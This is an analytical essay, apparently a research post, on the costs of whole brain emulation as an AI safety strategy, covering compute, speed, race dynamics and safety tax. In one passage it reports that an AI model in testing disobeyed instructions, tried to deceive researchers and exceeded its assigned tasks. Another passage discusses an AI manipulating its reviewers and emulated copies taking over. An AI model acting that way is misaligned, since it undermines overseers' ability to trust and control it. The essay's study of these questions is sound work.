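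However, an instance can't necessarily replace a person. Two thousand instances that all make the same mistake are no better than one. The owner of the chips would choose the emulation only if an hour of its work was worth more than an hour of all the instances' work combined. That is hard to imagine for work that divides into many independent pieces, such as reviewing documents, but easier to imagine for one long chain of reasoning, where extra instances may add little.

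### What AI companies spend now

Current spending on AI gives an estimate of what useful research costs without requiring a guess at how many tokens it takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Eight hours of emulation would cost $320,000, or 133 times as much. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, which is a fourteenth of the emulation's cost.

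The median researcher's AI thus costs more than a $200-an-hour professional, who would charge $1,600 for the day. Even at $30 per million output tokens, $2,400 buys 80 million, enough to write 27,000 short memos. Research evidently uses far more tokens per useful result than memo writing does.

The AI assists these researchers and does not replace them, so the overhead depends on how much work the AI does for $2,400. If it does as much as one researcher would in a day, the overhead is 133. If it does a tenth as much, the overhead is about 13, and if it does ten times as much, about 1,300. An emulated researcher would probably use such tools too, which would add to the $320,000.

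Spending on AI can rise without narrowing the cost gap between emulations and machine-learning systems. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured OpenAI's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, at list prices. If spending kept doubling at that pace, $2,400 a day would pass $320,000 in about seven months. Emulations would be no more competitive, because the researchers would be buying much more AI.

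The agents can now do much of the work unaided. In October 2026 they completed about 46 percent of the research tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They had a 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

How much a low success rate matters depends on why the agents fail. If failures are random and easy to spot, the user can try again. At a success rate of 25 percent, success takes four attempts on average, so a finished task costs four times as much as a single attempt. That is a small increase compared with an overhead of 133. If the model lacks an ability the task requires, more attempts won't help, however cheap they are.

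Some work may still be beyond the models' ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How fast the gap is growing

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

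An emulation would get only part of this benefit. Developers of machine-learning systems can switch to a smaller or better-trained model that reaches the same score with less computing. A faithful emulation has to go on simulating the same brain, so once its programmers have made the main software savings, it gets cheaper mainly when the hardware does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023. Both kinds of system benefit from better chips, so the ratio between their costs grows by what is left:

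13 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 8.7 times a year

If an emulation costs 100 times as much as machine learning for some job today, it would cost about 870 times as much a year from now and 7,600 times as much two years from now.

The result depends mostly on how fast the price of machine learning falls. Across Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for hardware, 36 to 66 percent a year, the 8.7 varies only from 7.8 to 9.6. Estimates for machine learning vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year, which is lower than Roodman and Bye's figure.

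| Price trend for machine learning | Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in the ratio | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 13-fold | 8.7-fold | 76-fold |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 11- to 13-fold | 115- to 163-fold |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | 4.7- to 6.7-fold | 22- to 45-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.4- to 6.7-fold | 11- to 45-fold |
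| Performance first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

The last row reflects a slowdown that Roodman and Bye found within each level of performance. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than savings in computing.

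One reader of the article also pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another argued that the cost of finished, open-ended work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. This fits the example of the corrected memo, where an hour of the professional's time costs the same however cheap the model becomes.

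The hardware figure may not fit emulations well either, because it measures peak arithmetic, whereas memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. If memory per dollar didn't improve at all, the ratio would grow at the full 13-fold rate. But some evidence suggests that chips are improving faster than their arithmetic speeds indicate. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which emulations also depend on. If emulations gained as much from these improvements as agents do, the ratio would grow about 5-fold a year.

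Emulations would meanwhile become cheaper relative to people. If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, an emulation that would cost 200 times a professional's pay today would match that pay in about 13 years, and one that would cost 400 times as much would match it in about 15. Around 2040, an emulation might cost no more per hour than the person it copied, yet be much less competitive with machine learning than it would be today.

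Since nobody can build an emulation yet, today's ratio matters less than the ratio when the first one runs. Even at the slowest rate in the table, five years would multiply today's ratio by about 300, turning an overhead of 133 into about 40,000. The average rate would multiply it by about 50,000 over the same period, but that figure deserves little weight because it assumes that an exceptionally fast trend continues without slowing.

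### Why a brain is an expensive way to do the work

The gap would stop growing if machine-learning systems approached the lowest possible cost of doing a task, and it could be modest if brains were already near that minimum. The memo's first argument against brains being near it is that evolution shaped them under constraints that don't apply to computers. The brain's learning methods had to work with the available chemistry and the speed at which nerve fibres carry signals.

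Also, much of the brain's activity serves functions that have little to do with abstract thought, such as controlling the body. But this can explain only part of the overhead. Even if 90 percent of the synapses were irrelevant to a task, leaving them out would reduce the computation required only about tenfold.

Another inefficiency is that the brain seems to have far more connections than its experience requires. A 30-year-old has about 180,000 synapses for every second lived. Developers of machine-learning systems can instead train a smaller network on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This takes more computation during training but less each time somebody uses the network.

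If Carlsmith's estimate is right and 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work by some method, one H100 could supply it at theoretical peak speed. Nearly all of the emulation's 20,000 chips would then be needed only to copy the brain's mechanism. But the estimate is uncertain by orders of magnitude, and nobody has written a program that does everything a brain does with that much computing power.

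The computer scientist Belkin goes further in *Lena, or the road not taken*, concluding that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated brains, because they carry the "legacy code" of evolution. The essay takes its title from Sam Hughes's 2021 short story about a man whose scanned brain runs in millions of copies, doing jobs such as driving vehicles, writing reports and translating. Current AI already matches or exceeds the fictional copies at many of these jobs. Belkin thinks simulating a brain to write computer code makes no more sense than using a human brain for long division.

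The analogy is good for well-defined tasks such as long division, which has a known procedure. Nobody has a procedure for choosing a research question or noticing that a whole project is based on a mistake. Brains didn't evolve for this work either, but engineers haven't necessarily found anything better.

Supporters of emulation can reply that copied people would do the open-ended work that models do badly. Epoch's test partly supports this reply, since the best models missed a standard that a competent employee can meet. But the advantage may not last until emulations exist, given that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on multi-hour research tasks in seven months.

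Even if it did last, employers could get the same human judgement from a biological person at about a two-hundredth of the price. Until chips become much cheaper, an emulation would be worth its cost only when a task needs a human mind and hiring another human wouldn't work, perhaps because the task needs one particular person or has to be done faster than a biological brain can think.

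## How many emulations, running how fast, would the strategy need?

A staff of 100 emulated researchers would need about 2 million H100s, or roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026. A large government or company could conceivably pay for that. An emulated workforce of a million would need 500 times the world's capacity. Emulations would also think much more slowly than the early proposals assumed. On chips like the H100, they would probably run at no more than five times real time, and possibly no faster than a living person.

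A project needs chips equal to the number of copies multiplied by the chips per copy, and it gets thinking time equal to the number of copies multiplied by their speed. Twenty copies at five times real time and 100 copies at real time both produce 100 years of thought per calendar year. They aren't interchangeable, though, because in that year each researcher has five years to follow a line of thought at the faster speed and only one at real time.

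### Why a four-year lead gives 20 years and not 4,000

The early case for emulation relied heavily on speed. Salamon and Shulman give the example of a four-year lead, as long as the one the United States had with the atomic bomb. Running at a thousand times real time, each emulation would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the rival caught up.

The practical speed limit is near five times real time, according to the memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate. The chips have to exchange spikes after every 0.1-millisecond step, so none can start the next step until all have finished. At five times real time, each step, including the exchange, has to finish within 20 microseconds.

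The arithmetic alone uses up more than half of that:

- Neurons per chip: 86 billion ÷ 20,000 = 4.3 million
- Operations per chip per step: 4.3 million × 345 = about 1.5 billion
- Time at 130 trillion 16-bit operations per second: about 11 microseconds

The remaining 9 microseconds have to cover delivering the spikes and waiting for the network. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, less than the arithmetic takes. A four-year lead at five times real time gives each emulation 20 years of thought.

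Even a fivefold speedup is optimistic, because it assumes that the chips reach their peak speed and do all the neuron arithmetic in 16 bits. A neuron close to its firing threshold may need more precision, and in 32 bits the arithmetic takes 22 microseconds, which exceeds the limit. Memory traffic is a bigger problem. Delivering spikes at five times real time needs at least 180 petabytes per second of rated bandwidth, which would take 60,000 H100s, or perhaps half as many if the developers had pruned the weaker synapses.

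Different hardware could raise the limit. Spreading the same brain over more chips would give each chip fewer neurons to update, but would raise the cost per copy. Chips with on-processor memory would reduce the memory delay. Programmers could also have the chips exchange spikes every few steps instead of after every step, because a signal takes at least a few tenths of a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse.

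A thousandfold speed-up would require a very different machine. Each step would last 0.1 microseconds, and the arithmetic alone would need more than 2 million H100s to emulate one person. A round trip across a data-centre network takes about a microsecond, or ten steps. Light travels only 30 metres in 0.1 microseconds, so the machine would also have to be very compact. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* concluded that large numbers of uploads would need a dense, three-dimensional computer, more like a brain, and doubted that anyone would mass-produce one by 2040.

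### What extra thinking time is worth

In another exchange under the same dialogue, one reader thought that a community of unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work could solve the alignment problem, if it has a solution. Another expected them to settle on a plausible-sounding answer that would kill everyone when somebody used it. Emulations running at a thousand times real time would do a hundred years of work in about five weeks. At five times real time they would take 20 years, so even if the first reader is right, the project would need a lead five times as long as the one in Salamon's example.

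A third reader wanted uploads to outpace dangerous AI instead of studying it, arguing that an AI can't overpower people who are faster and more intelligent than it is. Uploads running at five times human speed couldn't outpace AI, because language models already write much faster than that.

Research also depends on experiments, which wouldn't run any faster. If training an AI model takes a month, an emulation at five times real time waits five subjective months for the result. At a thousand times, it waits 83 subjective years. Salamon and Shulman saw an advantage in this speed difference, because computers would seem to the emulations to improve more slowly, making the AI programs in their experiments easier to keep track of. If chips improve 49 percent a year per dollar, an emulation at five times real time would see them improve only about 8 percent per subjective year. That would give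 researchers more time to think, but wouldn't get them data any sooner.

### How many people the world's chips could hold

The memo's projections of the world's AI computing draw on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast has the stock reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. If every chip ran emulations, the world could hold this many:

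| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Emulations at 40,000 chips each | Emulations on 1% of the stock, at 20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 450 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 |

The 2026 figure agrees fairly well with counts of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI put it at around 20 million in May. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would reach 36 to 39 million by the end of December, depending on which count is used.

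However, these counts measure the wrong thing for emulations, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic rather than its memory. Newer chips may be somewhat better for emulation than their ratings indicate. Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the computing capacity the company was selling by early 2026, has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but less than three times its 8-bit speed.

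The estimate also depends heavily on how much biological detail the emulation needs. Another reader of the uploading dialogue divided a rough figure for world computing, 10^22 FLOP/s, by the requirements in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The result was fewer than 10,000 emulated people if modelling each neuron's spikes is enough, and at most one if the model has to include the electrical behaviour of neurons' membranes and branches.

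The chips running each emulation also have to be close together. At five times real time, light in an optical fibre travels only about 4 kilometres per simulation step, so one emulation can't be split between distant data centres. This isn't a serious obstacle, because the largest data centre in June 2025 could have run 15 emulations. It had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record capacity was doubling every seven months.

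### A workforce, a laboratory or a few people

The most ambitious version of the strategy, in which emulations do much of the economy's work, is out of reach on hardware like today's. A million emulated workers would need 20 billion H100-equivalents, 500 times the projected stock for 2026. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take six and a half years to reach that total, and the emulations would use all of it. A fivefold speed-up would let 200,000 emulations do the same work, but they would still need 100 times the projected 2026 stock.

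Electricity would be a problem even sooner. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January count draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, and cooling and other data centre equipment roughly double that. One emulation would therefore use about 27 megawatts. A million would use 27 terawatts, several times the world's present electricity generation, so chips would have to become enormously more efficient to run that many.

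A research staff is much smaller. For 100 researchers at five times real time, on the optimistic assumption that 20,000 chips can run one at that speed:

- Chips: 100 × 20,000 = 2 million
- Cost: 2 million × $2 an hour × 8,760 hours = $35 billion a year
- Work: 100 × 5 = 500 subjective years per calendar year

This is within the range of what AI companies already have and spend. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size could run the 100 emulated researchers if it used almost all its computing power for them.

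The cost could easily be higher. An emulated person may need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and the reader who wanted a brain-like computer guessed that these would require 50 percent more computing. Another reader objected that people with severe paralysis remain sane and able to communicate. If the chips can run emulations only in real time, the same $35 billion buys 100 subjective years instead of 500.

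Leaving out learning would save memory, but the loss of ability would outweigh the saving. A reader of the uploading dialogue gave the example of an emulation of the string theorist Edward Witten that couldn't grow intellectually. It would know far more string theory than GPT-4, the best language model at the time, but couldn't write groundbreaking new papers as Witten does.

Enhancement starts with even fewer people, but its experiments need computing too. On 1 percent of the 2026 stock, a project could run 20 altered copies at a time at five times real time, for about $7 billion a year. In a year, it could give about 1,200 altered copies a subjective month each, which might be enough to see whether they had become better at mathematics. It would probably take years to see whether their loyalties had drifted. If each copy needed five subjective years, the project could test only 20 a year.

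### 100 copies or 87,500 employees

At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a senior professional costs $400,000 a year. The $35 billion for 100 emulated researchers would pay for about 87,500 such professionals for a year. If the emulations kept ordinary human hours, their 500 subjective years would amount to 500 years of professional work, and hiring people would provide 175 times as much. Even if the emulations worked every hour, without sleep or leisure, hiring people would provide 40 times as much.

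So an hour of the copied person's work has to be worth at least 40 hours of a well-paid stranger's. That could be true in research, where some problems go unsolved for decades until one person has the right idea, and 40 competent people may not be able to replace that person. Copies can also pursue different approaches without spending years explaining their assumptions to each other, because they start with the same ones. But nobody can know in advance that the next breakthrough will come from the same person as the last one. For $35 billion, a project could hire nearly everyone who had a good chance of producing it and have most of the money left.

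The case for copying is stronger when trustworthy people are scarce. A project that has to keep a secret can't hire 87,500 people, because some of them will talk, but it might be able to vet one person thoroughly and then make 100 copies. Salamon and Shulman expected copies of one person to have fewer problems coordinating. They also warned that a clan of such copies could take over, by economic means or by hacking. The copies would share the original's weaknesses, so an argument or a threat that corrupted one would probably work on the rest. A hundred copies therefore protect much less against a vetting mistake than a hundred different people do.

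Because the scan is fatal, the first copy only replaces a person the project could already hire for a salary. Running one copy in real time costs $350 million a year and adds no working hours. The project gains only from additional copies, higher speed, or things a biological person can't do.

### Uses that need only one or two copies

Some proposed uses depend on those last advantages and would need few enough copies that the computing required would be manageable. One is to keep an emulation as a working example of human values for researchers to study while they design other AI systems.

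The memo gives reasons to doubt that this is necessary. Researchers can interview and survey living people, and language models have already absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing. Whatever neuroscience discovers about how the brain forms values will probably be available before anyone finishes an emulation. One person may also be unrepresentative, and each additional person would require another destructive scan.

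Supporters' best reply is that an emulation allows experiments that are impossible with a living person. Researchers could put the same question to the same person in a thousand different ways, each time from the same saved state, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They could also trace each answer through the simulated brain. A thousand one-hour interviews would cost $40 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Interviewing a thousand professionals at $200 an hour would cost $200,000, but it would be a different experiment. An emulation could therefore plausibly serve as a scientific instrument, though researchers would learn only what one person values.

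A more demanding use is to find out what somebody would value after many years of careful thought. Fifty years of reflection at five times real time would take a decade and cost $3.5 billion. According to the memo, this is the hardest kind of behaviour to emulate, speed up or validate. Nobody could check the result against the living person, and small errors in how the synapses change could accumulate over the fifty years.

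An emulation could also serve as a trusted decision-maker, controlling a powerful AI system or approving its most important actions. According to the memo, adding emulations to oversight bodies would do little for legitimacy when living people with AI tools could do the job. Speed hardly changes this, since an hour's deliberation would still take an emulation 12 minutes. Supporters can offer a decision-maker whom the operators have already tested in thousands of rehearsed crises and can restore to the tested state before every real one, which is impossible with a living official. But this assurance depends on a faithful copy, and according to the memo, a scan could quite possibly produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane.

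It may also be hard to find the right person. One reader of the uploading dialogue expected few volunteers for a procedure that is certain to kill them, and feared that those who did volunteer would be unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers who kept attempting a peak that had killed 31 climbers, and people already dying of cancer as reasons to expect more. The strategy depends on choosing an exceptionally trustworthy person, so having few candidates would weaken it even if some of them were admirable.

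Emulations could also check the work of other AI systems, but they would read far too slowly to check all of it. An emulation reading at five times a typical speed of 250 words a minute would read about 1,900 tokens a minute. At that rate, one emulation would need a month without a break to read the 80 million tokens that OpenAI's median researcher could buy with a day's AI spending. To keep up, the company would need about 30 emulations for every researcher.

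Cheaper software would therefore have to do most of the checking and pass on only the suspicious cases. Living reviewers could read those at about a two-hundredth of the emulation's hourly cost, and five of them could match its speed. An emulation would be better mainly where the AI under review might manipulate its reviewers. A living reviewer remembers earlier conversations, so the AI could gradually win their confidence. Operators could give each case to a fresh copy of the emulation that had never dealt with the AI, although the AI could reuse an argument that worked on one copy on all the others.

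## Could a developer bear the extra cost while rivals use machine learning?

A developer that used emulations for all its work would need a lead of about two years to make up for a 100-fold overhead, and more than five years for a million-fold overhead. A lead of three to six months would make up for only a two- to fourfold overhead. A rich company or a government could afford to have emulations do a very small part of its work. But the emulations would probably arrive after the AI they were meant to replace, and the research behind them might help rivals too.

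### What competition does to safety

Bostrom and Shulman, who both wrote about emulation as a safer route, also helped build the best-known model of an AI race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

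A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win with any safety level below 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the second team would be no worse off for trying. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team can't win even by giving up all precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, because the second team would rather let a fairly safe rival win than win with a more dangerous AI. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

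More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases, and so does more information. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, have a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know every team's capability, the chance is 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 83 percent. AI companies publish their prices and test scores, so the real race is probably closer to the case with full information.

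An emulation-first developer either pays for an emulation or doesn't, so it can't choose an intermediate safety level such as 0.2. In the model, it can choose full safety only if its lead is at least the cost of safety multiplied by the enmity between developers. Friendlier relations would therefore reduce the lead it needs. But this assumes that rivals know how dangerous their own AI is. A rival that believed machine learning was safe would see no risk in winning, so the emulation developer would need a lead of at least the full cost of safety.

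The developer would also get little help from rivals following its example. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing laboratories finish this period in 18 months, while a common rule serving their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. They race because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger it adds. If one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow only partway toward it.

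Falling behind may also make it harder to stay careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind chose it more often. Companies may not behave like players in an experiment, but a developer that had just accepted much higher computing costs would be under the same kind of pressure.

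Emulated safety researchers might ease the race by speeding up safety work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their development speed at every moment. In the model, faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to hold back, but racing remains a possible outcome even when safety progresses almost as fast as development can.

### Converting the overhead into years of lead

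The race models measure safety in abstract units. A rough way to put the overhead in years is to ask how long ago machine learning cost as much as emulation would now. If the price of a given piece of work falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a developer with an overhead of P is as cost-effective as its rivals were this many years ago:

ln P ÷ ln 13

For an overhead of 100, that is 4.61 ÷ 2.56, or 1.8 years. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Its last column divides the 40 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 by the overhead, to show whether a developer could offset the overhead by buying more chips.

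| Overhead | Lead needed if prices fall 13-fold a year | Lead needed if prices fall 5-fold a year | Chips a rival would need to match the whole world's stock running emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 years | 8.6 years | 40 |

A developer therefore could not overcome the higher overheads by outspending its rivals. Even at an overhead of 100, a developer that controlled every AI chip in the world would get no more work done than a rival with a fraction of Google DeepMind's current computing power.

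The required lead also grows over time, because emulations get cheaper only as fast as chips do. At the rates in the previous sections, it grows by about ten months each year. A developer with a steady two-year lead could just cover an overhead of 100 at first, but would fall short after three months.

Shorter leads make up for much less. At a 13-fold fall per year, a company three months ahead of its closest rival could make up for an overhead factor of only 1.9, one six months ahead for 3.6, and one a full year ahead for 13.

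The four-year lead in Salamon's atomic-bomb example would cover a factor of about 29,000, at least at first. Leads that long are probably rare in AI, since Roodman and Bye suggest that competitors soon catch up with a company that offers a new ability.

This conversion applies only to work that machine learning can already do. It also equates a lower price with a lead, although research doesn't speed up in proportion to the computing used for it. In Gan's model, quadrupling a laboratory's research computing only doubles its speed. Computing also doubles every six months, so a slow laboratory partly catches up. Halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.

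Cutting research computing 100-fold in the same formula delays the end to 51 months, 2.8 years later than the racers. Cutting it 1,000-fold adds 4.4 years, and a million-fold 9.3 years. These delays are longer than the leads in the table's second column. The formula also understates the delays for emulation, because it assumes that the researchers become ten times as productive during the takeoff period, which improving AI would do but a faithful copy of a person would not.

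### Paying the tax on a small part of the work

A developer doesn't have to give emulations all its work. If they do a fraction f of it and machine learning does the rest, the total cost rises by a factor of:

(1 − f) + f × P

A developer willing to double its costs could have emulations do about 1 percent of the work at an overhead of 100 times, 0.1 percent at 1,000 times, or 0.0001 percent at 1,000,000 times. Doubling costs is equivalent to giving up about three months of lead, so a developer that far ahead of its closest rival could do this without falling behind.

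This is a much smaller safety tax than the overhead suggests. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, and lets the required ratio change as a technology becomes more powerful. Some dangers have solutions that cost little to apply once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as those in computer security, need continuing work as the technology changes. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for most technologies to peak while safety research is unfinished and then settle at a long-run level.

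Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak cost of safety probably matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay it. How suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and the long-run cost matter too. If safety never costs more than 0.1 percent of spending on capability, paying for it should be relatively easy. If it costs 1,000 times as much, developers will need "some very serious coordination".

An emulated workforce has about the worst possible pattern of costs, because they peak early with the scan and the neuroscience, and the overhead then keeps growing as machine learning gets cheaper. The costs of an emulated research staff could be more like those of the error-correcting codes, because its work would end once it had found a way to make machine-learning systems safe. The $35 billion a year for 100 emulated researchers is a little less than Anthropic's annual spending on computing and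 infrastructure, so the tax for a company of that size would be just under 100 percent, which is very expensive but far below 1,000 times.

Emulations that do only 1 percent of the work may not be able to make the rest safe. If untrusted machine-learning systems do the other 99 percent, the emulations have to notice what is wrong from the small part they see. And if the research staff takes ten years to solve the safety problem, the company has to bear the extra cost and keep its lead for that whole time.

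### Safety costs that developers have accepted

AI companies do give up some performance and revenue for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but in testing the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

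OpenAI's sacrifice was real but short. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a new product to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A delay of one to two months is equivalent to an overhead of about 1.2 to 1.5. Some of the delay may not have been a sacrifice, since customers don't want an assistant that lies to them.

Safety research also takes computing away from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer that sets aside a fifth of its chips needs 1.25 times as much computing in total to do the same amount of other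 work, and one that sets aside a third needs 1.5 times as much. A 100-fold overhead is equivalent to setting aside 99 percent.

Even a pledge of that size may not survive competition. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's superintelligence team, resigned in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

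OpenAI's behaviour shows that a company in ordinary competition will accept the equivalent of multiplying its costs by between 1 and 2 for a limited time. An emulation-first developer would have to accept a multiplier at least 50 times as large, and keep accepting it. OpenAI didn't have to choose between paying a hundredfold cost and releasing something it thought would be catastrophic, so we can't tell from its behaviour what it would do if it faced that choice.

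### The rival would already exist

Emulation will probably come after AI that can match human researchers, so its developer would enter a market that machine learning already dominated. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and thinks emulation is unlikely to come first.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called it "not crazy" to hope for a complete human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer on Princeton's fruit-fly connectome project replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and firmly expected AGI to arrive well before emulation.

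Advanced AI could greatly speed up emulation by tracing neurons, designing experiments and improving simulations. But djbinder points out that some steps are physical and have to happen in order. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how neurons learn. They need a first version of the learning rules before they can test a mouse emulation, and they should validate the mouse emulation before destroying a human brain. djbinder estimates six months from AGI to a human emulation if everything works the first time and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment, though more than a year is more realistic.

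Starting early would hardly help. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by nine days at most, because AI would later redo most of the work and the slow physical steps would remain.

A year could be too long to wait for emulation. In Gan's scenario, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists, and 3 months to go the rest of the way. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those last 3 months. If an emulation project began on the first day of this 18-month takeoff and took 12 months, its copies would have 6 months to work before the takeoff ended, and they would have no time if the project took 18 months. Cotton-Barratt also expects the required safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, which could be before the first emulation runs.

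Salamon and Shulman anticipated this order of events, suggesting that a partially controlled AGI might build emulations, which could then help to build a more sophisticated AGI. But the first AGI would have designed the scanner, the neuron models and perhaps the tests of whether the emulation was faithful. A developer would have less reason to want emulations if it trusted the AGI, and if it didn't, it would have to check all of this work without the AGI's help.

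### Research that rivals could use

An emulation project might also make its rivals stronger, because the research it needs speeds up brain-like AI. Salamon and Shulman thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could speed it up. But this research would also teach rivals the most about how brains work. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours raises a similar concern in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, that emulation technology could help people build less safe AI.

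*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* (2026), a post apparently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, develops this into an argument against the whole strategy. It argues that a true human emulation would probably be worth the risk, but that researchers will have to learn to reproduce one aspect of the brain at a time, such as how a neuron changes over hours or how a patch of cortex learns. On this view, they will have components that AI companies can use well before they can copy a person. Those companies need only a system that works, and they can train whatever is missing.

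The author therefore expects emulation research to do harm until it is almost finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the project would be too large and take too many years. Partial results also have customers. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

One reader replied that leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are already improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The author answered that the emulation strategy depends on a brain having some important ability that AI still lacks. If it does, a project close to copying a brain has already put that ability into a computer, where others can take it. Otherwise, the emulation wouldn't give its developer an advantage over AI.

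That answer is persuasive about an emulation meant to outperform AI, but less so about one valued only for its motives, because it doesn't need any ability that AI lacks. The amount of harm is also uncertain. djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. A possible reply in defense of the post is that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't yet advanced far enough to be dangerous.

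Byrnes agrees that a project that could make true human emulations would produce dangerous capabilities first, but makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. In Byrnes's view, the cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives, including those for compassion and other social feelings. AI developers could use the learning algorithms to build powerful systems. Safety researchers want to understand the drives because doing so might reveal how to give a system humane motives.

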